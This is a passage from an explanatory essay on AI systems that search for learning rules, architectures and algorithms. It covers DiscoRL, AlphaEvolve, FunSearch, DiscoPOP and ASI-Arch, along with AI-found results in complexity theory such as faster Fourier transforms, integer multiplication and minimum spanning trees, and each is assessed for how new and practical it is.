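In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the toy environments with complex ones and trained hundreds of agents in parallel. They call the resulting rules DiscoRL. A neural network called the meta-network sets the loss for the agent's actions and for several predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the initial learning rule is random.

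Much stayed the same as in human-designed algorithms. The agents were neural networks that learned from rewards by gradient descent, and they made some conventional predictions, such as the value of each action. People chose the environments and the algorithm that trained the meta-network. The search could therefore change what the agents predicted and how they used the predictions, but not the basic way they learned.

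The researchers found two main rules, named after the number of environments in which the search ran.

| Rule | Environments used in the search | Unseen environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with random levels), DMLab-30 (3D tasks), Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) |
| Disco103 | The same Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

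Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier human-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The search used the same games, so the score doesn't show how well the rule generalizes. But people also developed many of the competing algorithms on Atari, so the comparison is fairer than it looks.

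The unseen environments are a better test. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with more parameters and more training data than those used in the search. Disco103, which was discovered using a wider range of environments, was stronger than Disco57, so the added variety evidently led to a better rule.

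Some of the predictions had a recognizable meaning. They anticipated large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its future actions. Human-designed agents had already been predicting upcoming rewards as a side task since at least 2016. As with VeLO, nobody can work out the whole rule from the network's weights, but DiscoRL is a good candidate for a new component on the four-grade scale. It is not a new paradigm, because its agents still adjust weights by gradient descent in response to rewards.

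A learned rule can be represented as a neural network or in other forms, such as code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches, including evolving such networks and having language models propose code. Language models can also write new loss functions.

### Rediscovery as evidence

AutoML-Zero rediscovered gradient descent, which arguably shows that such a search could also find a learning paradigm nobody knows. Its evaluator measured only accuracy, and its random mutations did not depend on whether a human had published the result. If nobody had invented gradient descent before 2020, the same run would still have produced it. A language model that writes down gradient descent does not provide this evidence, because it could be repeating its training data.

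The counterargument is that the researchers already knew what a successful learning algorithm looks like. They provided matrices, a function that receives the right answer after each prediction, and an operation that returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which is the derivative of ReLU. All of these have other uses, and the researchers chose school mathematics to try to avoid bias. But someone who had never seen a neural network might have chosen a different memory or different functions, and the search might then have found nothing.

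Persistence may also depend on knowing that a solution exists. In a smaller version of the experiment, none of 30 runs with the basic search method beat a plain neural network. After four improvements to the method, about half of the runs did. The researchers could measure this progress without knowing what the winning program would look like, but they had good reason to continue after the early failures. In a search for an unknown paradigm, nobody could tell whether the search method needed more work or there was nothing to find.

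The paradigm that AutoML-Zero rediscovered is also unusually easy to reach in small steps. Even the seven-line program with the wrong error learned something, and each correction improved its score. Other good ideas may not work until several parts are in place, or may help only in large systems. Convolutions would have helped little in these tasks even if the search space had allowed them, because the random matrix destroyed the arrangement of the pixels.

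AutoML-Zero supports only the conclusion that blind search can find a new learning rule if the rule is short, works on small problems and is useful even when incomplete. Nobody knows how many undiscovered rules meet those conditions. There may be few, because such rules are also the easiest for people to find and test, so people have looked hardest for them.

In further experiments, Real and colleagues started the search from the two-layer network and changed the task. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, a well-known technique. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate to the sine of the absolute average weight, while none of the 30 two-class runs did. The researchers do not know why this helps. It may be a new component or a roundabout way to get a suitable learning rate on these tasks. In a blog post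 also called *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) write that they "have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

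## Program search guided by language models

AutoML-Zero's random mutations rarely produced several lines of code that work only in combination. A language model can write such lines together because its training data includes human code that combines them. For example, when asked to improve a training program, it might add a learning-rate schedule in a single edit. That edit would include a new setting, the formula that uses it, and the line that passes the result to the optimizer, none of which helps alone. Each proposal from a language model takes far more compute than a random mutation, but the search needs far fewer proposals. Most recent searches with language models test tens to thousands of programs, whereas AutoML-Zero tested a trillion.

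Two earlier Google DeepMind systems searched for algorithms by reinforcement learning, without a language model. AlphaTensor (2022) treated matrix multiplication as a game in which each move adds one step to a calculation. AlphaDev (2023) built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and some of them were added to a widely used C++ library. Researchers had to design each system's game for one kind of problem.

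### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, needed only a program with one function missing. In its best-known problem, the goal is to choose as many points as possible, with no three in a line, from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis, or 6,561 points. People wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities.

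A database held several separate populations of these functions. In each round, the system took two functions from one population and put them in a prompt, labelling the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. The model then wrote version 2. An evaluator ran it, and the database stored it with its score if the result was valid. Periodically, the system emptied the weaker half of the populations and restarted them with good functions from the rest.

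The best function produced a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs got that far.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the main differences between FunSearch and its successor.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One Python function, up to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
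| Time per test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones did not help | Large; better ones help |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

One round works as follows.

1. The system draws a parent program from the database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background that the user has supplied, such as equations or papers.
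3. A Gemini model writes an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and the text to replace it with. The original version used a fast model for most of the volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The database stores the program with its scores. It favours high scorers but also keeps programs of different kinds.

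AlphaEvolve's user supplies the starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the code that scores the results. The system can therefore work only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers but also gives exact answers for matrices of real numbers.

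AlphaEvolve found the matrix multiplication scheme by improving a standard program that searches for such schemes by gradient descent, rather than by writing the scheme directly. It improved the program through 15 mutations, with changes that included replacing Adam with AdamW, adding random noise, and adding a loss term that favours integers and half-integers. Most of these changes are familiar from neural network training, so the improved program looks like a recombination of known techniques, although the scheme it found was new.

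Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. Critics replied that people had needed only 48 multiplications since the late 1960s. Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two products of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which makes 32. The a₁a₂ terms depend only on the row and the b₁b₂ terms only on the column, so eight of each are enough for the whole matrix, bringing the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

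Both sides are right, because the schemes rest on different assumptions. Winograd's identity requires b₁b₂ to equal b₂b₁, which is true of numbers but usually not of matrices. His method therefore fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's schemes still work. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks five times over, so Strassen's method needs 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications and AlphaEvolve's needs 48⁵, or about 255 million. AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications for the 4×4 case in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues mention the other schemes in a footnote. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version of the 48-multiplication scheme that does not need complex numbers.

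AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices for 14 matrix sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

### Why a 23 per cent speedup saved 1 per cent

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One search produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres:

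priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would take half of each scores −3. A job that would take 20 per cent of the free processor capacity and 80 per cent of the free memory scores lower, at −5.25, because it would leave plenty of processor capacity but too little memory for most other jobs. Google applied the rule to all its data centres and reports that it recovers 0.7 per cent of their computing capacity on average.

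In another search, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a chip. The kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them into tiles. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average, but reduced total training time by only 1 per cent.

The gap arises because training spends most of its time on other things. If the kernel takes up a share f of the training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the new total is

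1 − f + f/1.23

If making the kernel 23 per cent faster cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of that time, or about 4 per cent if "23 per cent faster" means that it takes 23 per cent less time. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 per cent. To save 10 per cent of the total with a 23 per cent speedup, the kernel would have to account for more than half of the training time.

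A 1 per cent saving is still worth a lot on a very expensive training run, and Google says the search took days instead of months of engineering work. But the new tiling rule does not change what Gemini learns or how it learns. A separate search made an attention kernel 32 per cent faster for a model already in use, but the model as a whole speeds up by less because the kernel accounts for only part of its running time.

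### Evolution against repeated sampling

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. They tested each change on matrix multiplication and, for some parts, on the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one). Results were clearly worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of evolving it, and when they left background information out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse when they used only a small model, let the search change only the loss function, or stopped the system from improving its own instructions.

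AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but there are several open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, sometimes using an open model with 30 billion parameters.

Open versions also let researchers test whether such complex search methods are necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. The comparison covered nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent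 sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and showing the model earlier programs did so on six.

The formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three other methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

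These results can be reconciled with AlphaEvolve's own tests, which they seem to contradict. The more successful of the two simple methods also builds on earlier programs and lacks only selection by score. Some problems also seem to need many small improvements. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more hints, so this comparison doesn't show which of its advantages mattered. Gideoni and colleagues could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. They note that a very simple loop later competed with AlphaEvolve in searches for formal proofs, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment.

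Other studies support this. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) divided a budget of 200 proposals into one, two, five or ten evolutionary runs. On its hardest numerical task, all four splits did about equally well, with one long run and ten short ones slightly ahead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method. This often matched or beat the run's final result, which means that much of what evolution does late in a run amounts to tuning.

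### AlphaEvolve since its general release

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), reports gains inside and outside the company. At Google, AlphaEvolve reduced unnecessary writing to storage in the Spanner database by 20 per cent and the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. The payments company Klarna used it to test nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines while improving the model. The advertising group WPP used it to search for better model architectures and raised the accuracy of its predictions by 5 to 10 per cent.

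This is marketing material, so it leaves out failed projects. It also doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with repeated sampling or with a few weeks of ordinary engineering. It is good evidence that companies find the tool useful, but the machine learning gains it lists are all improvements to existing systems rather than new ways of learning.

### A loss function written as code

A language model can also rewrite the rule that a learning system follows. DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu, Samuel Holt, Claudio Fanconi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a loss function for training chatbots on human preferences. Each training example is a pair of answers, one of which a person preferred. Let x measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. DPO, a popular human-designed method, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−x)), which falls steadily as x grows.

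The researchers showed GPT-4 earlier loss functions with their scores and asked for a new one as code. They then trained a model of seven billion parameters with it, scored the model's answers and added the result to the prompt. After about 100 proposals they picked several good ones for further tests, and this one became DiscoPOP:

loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x), where s = sigmoid(x/0.05)

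The formula switches smoothly from the DPO loss for negative x to an exponential loss for positive x. Near zero, the loss rises from 0.79 at x = −0.1 to 0.85 at x = 0 and 0.87 at x = 0.1, so for a short stretch it penalizes the model for improving. A person would probably have rejected the formula for that reason. The researchers guess that the dip may help with pairs that people labelled wrongly.

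DiscoPOP did as well as DPO or somewhat better on several tasks that the search had not used, but it has not replaced DPO. It recombines existing ideas, since both losses in its formula were already known, as was blending two functions with a sigmoid.

### ASI-Arch and the "AlphaGo moment"

The largest claims concern architectures. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, released by a Chinese team in July 2025, announced 106 new designs and a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of discoveries had risen in proportion to the computation used. The title refers to the Go program whose moves surprised human champions, and many researchers dismissed it as hype. The current version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), drops the comparison with AlphaGo and reports 105 designs.

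The system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention avoids the slowness of full attention on long texts: it keeps a memory of fixed size, a matrix S, and updates it after each word. In DeltaNet, the human design from which the search started, the update is

new S = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The vector k works like an address, and v is the content to store there. The memory currently returns Sk for that address, so the update corrects part of the error between Sk and v. This update is the delta rule, which Chalmers's search had rediscovered, applied inside the network as it processes its input.

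In ASI-Arch, language models proposed changes to DeltaNet, wrote the code, fixed errors and analysed the results. They could draw on about 150 notes summarizing some 100 papers written by humans. Each design's score combined its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's rating of its novelty and elegance. ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The researchers tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the human designs, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

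The table shows the largest models' average accuracy, in per cent. The search used the first group of benchmarks to choose designs, but not the second.

| Model | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 |

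The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points over all 14 benchmarks, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. But its lead was 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues give one score per model and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the lead of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. The new designs also needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly, so DeltaNet might have caught up with equal training time.

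Most of the five add several parallel paths and a gate that decides how much of each to use. The researchers had a language model trace the origin of each idea in the 105 winning designs. It attributed 48.6 per cent to the human papers, 44.8 per cent to the system's own experiments and 6.6 per cent to original ideas. The share of original ideas was higher among the other designs, at 10.4 per cent. A language model's judgement of originality is only a rough guide, but the winners clearly recombined well-tested parts such as gates and convolutions.

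Later systems have continued the search for linear attention. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also starts with about 150 notes from 100 papers. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) found a more focused change, Context-First DeltaNet, in only 63 tests. It adds to the memory a vector that contributes the same amount whatever the address, much like the bias of a neuron. After each word, the network updates this vector first and then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error. The design beat newer relatives of DeltaNet at 150 million parameters and stayed effective at 1.3 billion. Its main novelty is the order of the updates, so one could call it either a recombination or a small new component.

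### Dividing the work between model and search

Three systems from 2026 divide the work differently. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduced AgentNAS, in which a language model builds the search space. The model first designs a complete network over up to 160 trials. It then splits that network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary evolutionary search looks for the best combination.

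AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 varied tasks. The language model improved its designs quickly and then stalled, and switching to a conventional search at that point often helped. Over ten repeats of six tasks, however, the conventional search brought a significant gain on only three. Random search within the slots did about as well as evolution. On a task with tiled pictures, searching within the slots reached an error of 11.3 per cent after 160 trials, compared with 69.1 per cent after 1,000 trials in a general-purpose space. As in earlier architecture search, the search space mattered more than the search strategy, but here a language model had designed the space.

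*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMasTool, a method that leaves fewer decisions to the language model. It collects 1,422 ready-made modules from public code. An algorithm decides what kind of change to make and often which modules to use, and the model fills in the details. In short tests, networks reached 28.6 per cent accuracy when the model wrote the design itself, 33.4 per cent when it chose among structured changes, and 40.8 per cent with the full method. The model had only eight billion parameters, so a stronger one might make better use of more freedom.

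*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model the most freedom, with no starting network and no list of parts. It arranges all designs in a family tree and rates each branch by its most successful descendants. In three runs of 100 designs each, this evolutionary search gave an average accuracy of 97.25 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.71 per cent for repeated independent generation. The best network from the longer runs had an error of 2.05 per cent. ProxylessNAS, a conventional search from 2019, had already reached 2.08 per cent with a smaller network, although the two used different training recipes.

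### Training data as the new search space

Without a fixed list of parts, LLMasTool found networks that no search strategy could have found in Dong and Yang's benchmark. The best network in the benchmark correctly classifies 94.37 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.51 per cent of those in the harder CIFAR-100. LLMasTool reached 95.31 and 77.83 per cent with the same limits on network size and the same training procedure.

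But the new parts still came from people. When Yoshimura and colleagues restricted LLMasTool to basic modules and those of its starting network, its accuracy in the short tests fell from 40.8 to 33.2 per cent. Language models also draw on human designs when they write the parts from memory. On a fluid-flow problem, all three models that Jeong and colleagues compared began with a Fourier neural operator, a design published for such problems in 2020. The choice was sensible, but it shows how strongly training data can steer a search even when there are no formal limits on what the model can write.

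Known ideas can also be mistaken for discoveries. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a university laboratory as saying that AlphaEvolve "independently rediscovered" a 1990s formula for human mortality with no prior knowledge of the literature. The laboratory may not have supplied any papers, but the formula was very probably in Gemini's training data.

The search can still go beyond the model's training data. The 48-multiplication scheme was in no textbook, and the search reached it through a series of ordinary edits. As with AutoML-Zero, a long series of changes can succeed if the intermediate steps improve the score. The search would not find an idea that the model almost never writes and that lowers the score until every part is in place, even though the search space contains it.

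## Algorithms that AI has found in computer science

Most of the learning methods that machines have found recombine known parts. In autumn 2026, language models solved harder problems in theoretical computer science, the field that studies how many steps a computation needs. Specialists had worked on these problems for decades, and several of the answers contradicted what most of those specialists believed.

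On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results produced by an unreleased model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson picked out about a dozen in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and wrote that any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area. According to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), the model tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly one in ten, with about three hours of computing for each.

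### The Fourier transform

A Fourier transform turns n measurements of a signal, such as a short piece of sound, into the strengths of the n frequencies it contains. Each output is a weighted sum of all n inputs, so the obvious method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the list of measurements in two, transforms each half in the same way and combines the results. The list can be halved log₂ n times, and each round takes about n steps, so the total is about n log₂ n. MRI scanners, mobile phones and much scientific software depend on the FFT.

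In 60 years, nobody had found a way to compute the Fourier transform in less than n log n time, and that seemed to be the limit. One of OpenAI's October papers lowered it to n(log n)^(1−ε). *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) reports that ε is 10⁻¹³, so the result is amazing but has no practical value for now.

On 24 November, an OpenAI paper almost completely settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Each step in a linear circuit computes a weighted sum of two numbers that are already available, and the aim is to use as few steps as possible. The paper proves that n√(log n) steps are necessary, up to a constant factor, and that n(log n)^(1/2+ε) are enough for any ε > 0.

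| Formula | Value for n = 2²⁰ (about a million) |
|---|---|
| n² | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| n log n | 20,971,520 |
| n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 10⁻¹³ | 20,971,519.999994 |
| n√(log n) | 4,689,374 |

The October formula saves six millionths of one step. The November formula saves a factor of about 4.5, but the table leaves out the constants that multiply each formula, and the paper doesn't give them. If the new method's constant is more than 4.5 times that of the FFT, the FFT is still faster for a million samples. If it is ten times as large, the new method is faster only when √(log n) exceeds 10, which takes more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, adds that linear circuits may use huge or numerically delicate weights, and that they don't count the time spent moving data, which is much of the running time on real computers.

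The lower bound impressed specialists at least as much as the algorithm, because a lower bound must rule out every possible circuit, including those nobody has thought of. Jacques Morgenstern had proved in 1973 that n log n steps are necessary if no weight is larger than one. Without such restrictions, nobody had shown that any specific transform of this kind needs more than a constant times n steps.

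The algorithm starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs. It processes many inputs together with shifted signs, so that a polynomial predicts almost every output exactly. The few exceptions are known in advance, and the algorithm corrects them separately.

### Integer multiplication

The method taught at school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. People assumed for millennia that nothing could be faster. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, then 23, found a way to multiply two numbers by cutting them in half and doing three half-size multiplications instead of four. Later methods use the FFT:

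1. Write each number as a list of digits, and take the FFT of both lists.
2. Multiply the two transformed lists entry by entry.
3. Reverse the transform. For 12 × 34, this gives 3, 10 and 8.
4. Carry the tens, which turns 3, 10 and 8 into 408.

In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in O(n log n) steps, which most experts expected to be the fastest possible. Nobody had proved that, and Murtagh's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* still described the question as open in July 2026.

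OpenAI's October algorithm keeps the four steps but replaces the FFT inside them. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) explains the replacement for programmers. The new method uses lists whose length is a product of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5, and arranges the values in a grid with one axis for each prime. Value number 7 goes in row 1 and column 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. Small transforms along every row and then every column give the transform of the whole list.

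All of that was already known. The main trick is to run the small transforms along all the axes at the same time. Each small transform consists of basic steps that mix two values, and carrying out a group of these steps at once amounts to a Walsh transform. The algorithm then adds and subtracts blocks that have reached the same stage, which lets it process a huge batch of Walsh transforms with slightly less computation than doing them one by one.

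The result beat Harvey's own, so he was well placed to judge it. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he calls the bound "utterly ridiculous" but plausible, and credits the model with "brilliant ideas". He writes that, unlike most of OpenAI's other results, this one was not expected to be true.

### Other beliefs that turned out to be wrong

Both AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's model have found faster ways to multiply matrices. The school method takes n³ steps to multiply two n×n matrices. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, and AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications, used repeatedly on blocks, takes about n^2.79. By 2024, people had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, but with methods far too cumbersome to use. OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October with a completely different approach, and in November it proved that no method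 can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, and writes that proving it was higher had seemed not much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for another surprising algorithm, which Virginia Williams and Josh Alman wrote up. It solves the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had conjectured for half a century that this takes essentially n² steps for a list of n numbers, but the new algorithm takes n^1.9992. If the constant factors were equal, it would save about 1 per cent of the steps on a list of a million numbers.

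Buterin describes most of the new algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they would be worth using only on inputs larger than anyone will ever need. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some of the ideas to lead to practical uses once people understand them.

### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. If the three possible roads between pairs of three villages cost 2, 3 and 7, the villages should build the first two. In general, the most expensive road on any loop is unnecessary.

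Otakar Borůvka gave the first algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem in 1926. By 2000 Bernard Chazelle had an algorithm that runs in nearly linear time, where linear time means a number of steps proportional to m, the number of possible connections. It takes m × α steps, and α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could exist. An algorithm from 1995 that makes random choices takes linear time on average. The open question was whether an algorithm could guarantee linear time without randomness. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on this question.

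On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. They state that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Their own work was to verify and then simplify the argument.

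Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapts the method, whose core works roughly like this:

1. Each point lists its cheapest connections to a number of different neighbours.
2. The algorithm picks a small set of points, called portals, so that every full list contains at least one. It links each point with a full list to a portal on that list.
3. Take a connection between two points that costs at least as much as each point's link to its portal. The algorithm replaces it with a connection between the two portals, which produces a much smaller network, and repeats the procedure there.
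4. If cheaper connections already join the two portals, the original connection is the most expensive on a loop, and the algorithm discards it.

This is a proof that few comparisons between costs are enough. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast that was. The new proof therefore also shows that their algorithm runs in linear time.

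The constants fell quickly. On 27 November, L. Eriksson gave an explicit limit of 944 comparisons per connection. For a million connections, that is 944 million comparisons, while sorting them by cost takes about 19 million. Before the end of the month, Bosagh Zadeh, who also used OpenAI's models, had lowered the limit to 5.824 per connection and proved that some networks need more than 1.641. The lower limit gives about 5.8 million comparisons, fewer than sorting, but it ignores all other computation, and the method uses exhaustive searches that would take far too long in practice. The size of the constant in an early proof is therefore weak evidence of whether an idea is practical now or will become so.

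### Linear programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a weighted sum, given limits on other weighted sums. A bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cake that its flour, sugar and oven time allow. Airlines and factories solve such problems with thousands of variables.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can always be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. But in Khachiyan's method and its successors, the number of arithmetic operations also depends on how many digits the prices and limits have. If the bakery gave its prices to a thousand decimal places instead of two, the guarantee would become much weaker, even with the same number of products and ingredients. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations would depend only on the number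 of variables and limits. Stephen Smale included the question of whether such an algorithm exists in a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century.

People had solved only special cases. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) handles those where the table of weights has at most two nonzero entries in each row, or at most two in each column. In the bakery, each recipe would have at most two ingredients, or each ingredient would be used in at most two products. The mathematician Gil Kalai has since reported that AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs in general. Software already solves most practical linear programs quickly, so here too the gain is mainly theoretical.

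### A gadget in 2025, a whole proof in 2026

Work on hardness of approximation shows how much the AI's share of a proof grew in a year. This field studies how close to the best answer a fast algorithm can get. In the problem MAX-4-CUT, for example, the goal is to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups.

In 2025 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve on such problems. A known method for proving hardness requires a gadget, a small network that translates pieces of a problem known to be hard into pieces of the new one. Program search is well suited to finding gadgets because a computer can score each one by the strength of the theorem that would follow from it. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points, which the researchers used to prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than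 98.7 per cent of the best answer to MAX-4-CUT unless P = NP, down from the earlier limit of 98.83 per cent. People supplied the rest of the proof and knew exactly what the search had to find.

OpenAI's October release contained a complete proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which determines exactly how well many problems can be approximated. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She and her colleagues first had to understand the proof, because the paper was so badly written that she needed AI to read it.

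### How new the ideas are

On the four-grade scale, the multiplication algorithm is mostly a recombination, with at least one new component in how it handles the batch of Walsh transforms. The spanning tree method and the November Fourier transform also seem to contain new components. The fourth grade concerns how a system learns, so it does not apply to these results.

First impressions can overstate or understate how new a result is. On the day of the release, Moshkovitz described the central construction in the Unique Games proof as "some alien craziness". Three weeks later, having studied it with Khot and others, she called it a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test", which made it a new version of a classic tool in the field. It is still not a small idea, since experts had known the Hadamard code for decades without seeing how to do this. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved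 VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. In Aaronson's early reading, both proofs combine a highly original compression step with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in logic.

Opinions about the models changed even faster. In August 2026, Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, still judged them "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By 20 October, Harvey thought an automated system could solve hard problems far better than any human. Still, the October release did not include P ≠ NP, and Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect AI to settle that question soon.

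### Proof and experiment as evaluators

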